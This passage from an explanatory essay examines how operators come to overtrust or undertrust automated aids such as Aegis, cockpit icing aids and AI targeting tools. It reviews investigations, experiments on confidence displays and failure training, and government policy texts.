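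Ding traces the steps from development to accident rather than relying on counting. The auditors' findings about Aegis are good evidence for one of those steps because they predate the shootdown. But such evidence can show that a display was likely to mislead a crew without showing that it did.

Undertrust is even harder to trace, because operators seldom record their doubts about a machine. Designers, however, write specifications, contracts and test reports before an accident happens. Design will therefore tend to look like the better-supported explanation, even when distrust mattered more.

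Investigators' findings also depend on what they examine. Fogarty set out to establish what information Rogers had, whether it was valid and what else affected his decision. By Ding's count, Fogarty's 153-page report refers to Rogers more than 70 times and to the operators' experience nearly 20 times, but never names RCA. Ding adds that the officers who staff such boards usually want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials.

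This is a fair criticism of the inquiry's scope, but the absence of RCA's name is not evidence that RCA's design caused the accident. The Navy's reviewers did consider design. In his endorsement of the report, Admiral Crowe recommended more "human engineering" of the Aegis displays, so that a captain could pick out crucial information without looking back and forth between screens. He did not ask why the Navy had accepted the existing displays. The civilian board that investigated the McCain accident also criticised the ship's touch screens.

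Leveson (2020), an engineer who studies software and accidents, observes that major losses such as the Columbia space shuttle and the Fukushima nuclear disaster owed at least as much to social and organisational factors as to technical ones. She says this of "well investigated" losses, which matters because investigators seldom find organisational causes unless they look beyond the people who were there. Similarly, investigators can neither find undertrust nor rule it out if they never ask operators how much they had trusted a display before the accident.

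## How can operators be warned of errors and still use correct output?

A remedy can reduce both overtrust and undertrust only if it helps the operator distinguish correct output from incorrect output. Some remedies do this, but others only make the operator more sceptical.

### Showing the machine's confidence

Displaying a machine's confidence in each output can help. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural-network aid helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw a continually updated display of its current confidence.

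The pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working. They may have had fewer stalls because they followed wrong advice less often, rejected correct advice less often, or both. But their better estimates suggest they had become better calibrated, not just more cautious.

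The other pilots knew the aid's overall reliability, which is more than a general warning provides, but this evidently wasn't enough for them to decide what to do in a particular case. Part of the benefit also came from changing a bad initial response, which operators can do only if they see its result in time. Captain Rogers had no such chance after the Vincennes launched its missiles.

A confidence display works only if the machine's confidence tracks its accuracy. In the invented example used earlier, the machine is right in 950 cases out of 1,000, and the operator is right 80 percent of the time on her own. The machine now reports low confidence in 100 of the 1,000 cases. She decides those herself and follows the machine in the other 900.

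| | Errors in 900 high-confidence cases | Errors in 100 low-confidence cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| She ignores the display and always follows the machine | 9 | 41 | 50 |
| She uses the display | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| She uses it, but the low-confidence cases are hard for her too | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| She uses it, but the machine's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy | 45 | 20 | 65 |

In the third row she is right in only 55 of the 100 difficult cases, while the machine is right in 59, so she should have followed it even when its confidence was low. This could easily happen in practice, since fog or clutter that interferes with a sensor may also confuse a person. In the last row the display causes undertrust by leading her to take control in 100 cases where the machine is as reliable as usual.

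That last problem is serious for language models. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the uncertainty of these models is harder to calculate reliably than that of earlier predictive systems. The models also tend to state false information as fluently and confidently as true information, so their tone doesn't help operators tell the two apart either.

*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a policy brief on soldiers working with intelligent machines, reports mixed evidence on whether people benefit from seeing a machine's uncertainty. In one series of studies, people worked with a simulated robotic mule that accompanied an infantry squad. They understood the robot best when it displayed its intent, its reasoning and the likely outcome, and information about its uncertainty did not raise their trust further. Other research cited in the brief found that people trust machines more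 when the machines express uncertainty, and that people and machines then perform better together.

However, such a display should be judged by whether people make better decisions, as the pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study did, rather than by whether they trust the machine more. Operators should trust an output less when the display shows low confidence in it, so a display could be useful even if average trust stayed the same.

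### Information without a recommendation

Designers can also have a machine report what it has detected and leave the response to the operator. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a 2001 experiment on icing in which Sarter and Schroeder tried this. One aid showed pilots whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane, and a second also recommended a response. Pilots did considerably better with either aid when it was right, but worse than with no aid when it was wrong, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that something didn't fit. The harm was greater with the aid that made recommendations.

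Manzey and colleagues did not find the same pattern in their own experiment. They had 56 engineering students look after a simulated life-support system, some without help and others with one of three aids. The simplest aid diagnosed faults, another also recommended actions, and the most automated carried out the repair once the student approved it. Students did better with an aid, and how much better depended on how much the aid did. Automation bias appeared with all three aids.

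Withholding recommendations may therefore not prevent overtrust, and it gives up some of the help that a good machine can provide. It also does not prevent undertrust or misreading. Aegis gave the Vincennes crew Flight 655's altitude without interpreting it, and they still wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending.

### Training with real failures

Instructors can let trainees see a machine fail before a failure could do harm. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared this approach with a warning. They trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. Students could click to reveal system readings, which let them check the aid's diagnoses or look for faults it had missed.

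All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, it worked perfectly for half of them and missed two of the ten faults for the other half. In the test, 14 faults occurred over 100 minutes. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned only | Warned, and saw missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
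| Failed to catch the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to catch the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |
| Share of relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The groups were tiny, as the percentages for the first missed fault fit 8 students out of 10 and 2 out of 11, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. Every student had heard the warning, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it had any effect. But the warning clearly did not make most of them vigilant. They kept treating the aid's silence as a sign that all was well, the opposite of what we would expect if reminding people that an aid can fail were enough to make them undertrust it.

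After a single real failure during the test, the students who had only been warned improved, and by the second missed fault they did almost as well as those who had trained with failures. But they had to miss a fault to learn what the others had learned in the classroom. This is a strong argument for training with failures wherever the first missed fault could kill someone.

The effect was also narrow, because people lost trust only in the function that had failed. Lee and See would call this high specificity. Students who had seen the aid miss faults checked more often while it was silent, but they were no more careful with its diagnoses. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were no more watchful when the aid was silent.

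This result suggests that instructors can expose one weakness without causing undertrust in the machine's other functions. But trainees would have to see every important function fail, which makes the training expensive. The result also may not hold for every machine. Bahner and colleagues contrast it with Muir and Moray's 1996 finding that distrust did spread from one function to another.

Bahner and colleagues did not measure how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so the experiment can't rule out that failures in training cause undertrust. More checking is not itself a sign of undertrust, because an operator who checks a correct output and then accepts it has lost only time, though time can matter a great deal. The students who had seen failures looked up about a third more readings while the aid was silent. The air-defence adviser on the Vincennes could hardly have made such extra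 checks while handling the ship's reports on two fights at once.

Realistic training may also give trainees a false idea of how often a machine fails. The aid missed two training faults in ten, because at a rate of one in 1,000 a trainee might finish the course without seeing a failure. If the real equipment missed one fault in 1,000, a trainee who relied on the training rate would expect it to miss faults 200 times as often as it did. Good experience afterwards may not fully correct this, since Manzey and colleagues found in a second experiment that failures affected people more strongly than reliable performance did. An instructor could reduce the danger by explaining that the failures were staged and giving the true rate.

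About one in five of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis did so even after looking up every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Manzey and colleagues distinguish three explanations for such errors: people don't check all the evidence, they see contrary evidence but discount it, or they look at it without taking it in. Training people to check more helps only with the first.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research on overreliance, is more pessimistic. It concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects both experts and beginners, alone or in teams, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. These conclusions can be reconciled with the experiments. Practice with a machine that always works gives people no reason to watch it, but staged failures do, and in Bahner's experiment they reduced missed faults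 without eliminating them.

### Evidence that a machine works

All this training aims to correct overtrust. Operators who doubt a good machine could be helped by seeing its full record, including its failures. A list of successes alone would encourage trust indiscriminately, just as a list of failures encourages doubt. The four confirmed saves of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, for example, show that it can work. To decide how far to trust it, a pilot would also need to know how many flights those saves came from, how often the system failed to act, and how often it took control when nothing was wrong.

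According to Konaev and colleagues, people lose trust in a machine especially quickly if it makes a mistake early on. Telling operators the machine's actual error rate at the start might reduce this loss of trust, because the first mistake would no longer surprise them.

### Getting people to check advice from AI

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, as Kahn and colleagues summarise it, found that the most effective designs against automation bias get users to engage critically with AI advice and verify it for themselves. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or take too much mental effort, particularly among people who know little about AI. This fits the earlier finding that telling people why an aid errs can raise their trust in it, whether or not that trust is warranted.

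One way to get an independent view from people is to have them answer before they see the advice. Most experiments on AI advice do this with every participant, so they can't show what difference the order makes. Answering first could help, because it gives people something to compare the advice with, or hurt, because it gives them an answer to defend.

Operators also need to be able to verify the advice. In the five harder rounds of the West Point experiment, one of the three features that distinguished friendly aircraft from enemy ones was completely hidden, so respondents could not check the advice against what they saw. Someone told to verify advice in such a case cannot find out whether it is right and has only her general attitude to AI to rely on. The same instruction can therefore improve her judgment on one task but only make her more sceptical on another.

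The cadets' general attitudes show why that is a poor guide. Kahn and colleagues compared cadets with the public by subtracting the percentage who disagreed with a statement from the percentage who agreed. By this measure, cadets were more likely than the public to say that AI has many beneficial uses (88 against 73) and to worry about its dangers (36 against 16). The public tended to agree that AI is more accurate than humans (27), while cadets tended slightly to disagree (−7). Yet the two groups had nearly the same average trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

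People can evidently be both enthusiastic and wary, but whether AI is more accurate than humans depends on the system and the task, so no general belief about it can be well calibrated. A cadet who doubts that AI is more accurate will be right about some systems and will undertrust others. Kahn and colleagues conclude that overtrust and algorithm aversion may need separate remedies, since reducing one does not automatically reduce the other. Their evidence includes the doubtful aversion rate, but the signal detection account supports the same conclusion.

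### What official texts ask for

Governments have focused mostly on overtrust. In 2023 the United States published the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. Under one provision, states should train personnel to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations" of AI systems, both to help them make judgments suited to the context and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

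A group of government experts at the United Nations is discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Kahn and colleagues quote similar language from the group's provisional text of May 2025, under which states would take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Neither passage mentions the opposite error, undertrust.

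A state that fully followed the declaration's provision would nonetheless also address undertrust, because an operator who understands a system's capabilities as well as its limitations should be less likely to reject correct output. The UN passage lacks this balance, so a military could satisfy it by making its operators sceptical of everything.

Both passages also attribute the problem to individual bias and leave out orders from above. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and not with a biased operator. An organisation can cause undertrust in the same way. Patriot crews had to obey the Army's early ban on the automatic mode, whatever they thought of it.

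### The case for putting overtrust first

Governments have good reasons for this emphasis. Kahn and colleagues argue that AI errors now tend to look plausible, whereas an obvious failure makes the operator cautious. Experienced professionals can also accept a machine's output against the evidence. In a simulator study that Konaev and colleagues describe, all 25 pilots who received an automated engine-fire alert shut the engine down, although all the other engine readings were normal. Some may have doubted the alert but acted anyway, because ignoring a real fire would be far worse than losing a healthy engine.

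Staffing is another reason, because automation can leave far fewer people who might notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 during the Iraq war.

Overreliance may also get worse with time. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who let AI do their thinking can lose the skill and motivation to solve problems themselves, which leaves them less able to judge when to trust the AI. Undertrust doesn't have this effect on skill, because an operator who refuses a machine's help keeps practising the task.

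Accurate machines may make people careless, but this matters less than it seems to because they also give people fewer wrong outputs to follow. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. But suppose an operator follows 90 percent of the wrong outputs from a machine that is right 99 percent of the time. She will make 9 such errors in 1,000 cases. If she follows only half the wrong outputs from a machine that is right 80 percent of the time, she will make 100. Training that made her as wary of the better machine as of the worse one could prevent only a few errors, and could easily cause more than it prevented.

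### The case for attention to undertrust

People may worry more about overtrust partly because of how they assign blame. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research that found people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. An operator who fails to act on a correct warning therefore attracts less attention than one who strikes the wrong target on a machine's advice.

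However, rejecting a machine's output can also lead to an attack. An operator who doubts a correct all-clear, as in the invented warship example, may fire on a harmless aircraft. Governments adopt these texts largely to protect people from mistaken attacks, but doubting a machine is a safeguard only when its output favours attack. A rule that simply encouraged scepticism would make errors like the one in the example more likely.

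Disuse can also endanger people in ordinary operations. Konaev and colleagues cite an estimate from RAND, an American research institute, that a convoy in which unmanned trucks followed a manned one would expose 37 percent fewer soldiers to danger. Soldiers who refused to use such trucks would lose that protection. But Konaev and colleagues also judged in 2021 that most machine-learning systems were not ready for operations, because they coped badly with new situations and an enemy could deceive them. Distrust of those systems was warranted, and a campaign to raise trust in them would have been dangerous.

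Without worrying any less about automation bias, governments could ask militaries to report, for each system, the share of wrong outputs that operators follow and the share of correct outputs that they reject. A military could collect both figures in the same exercise, because the testers would already know which outputs were right. The exercise would need plenty of correct outputs as well as wrong ones, and harmless aircraft as well as hostile ones. It would also need crews who could not guess when the next threat was due, as crews could in the early tests of Aegis.
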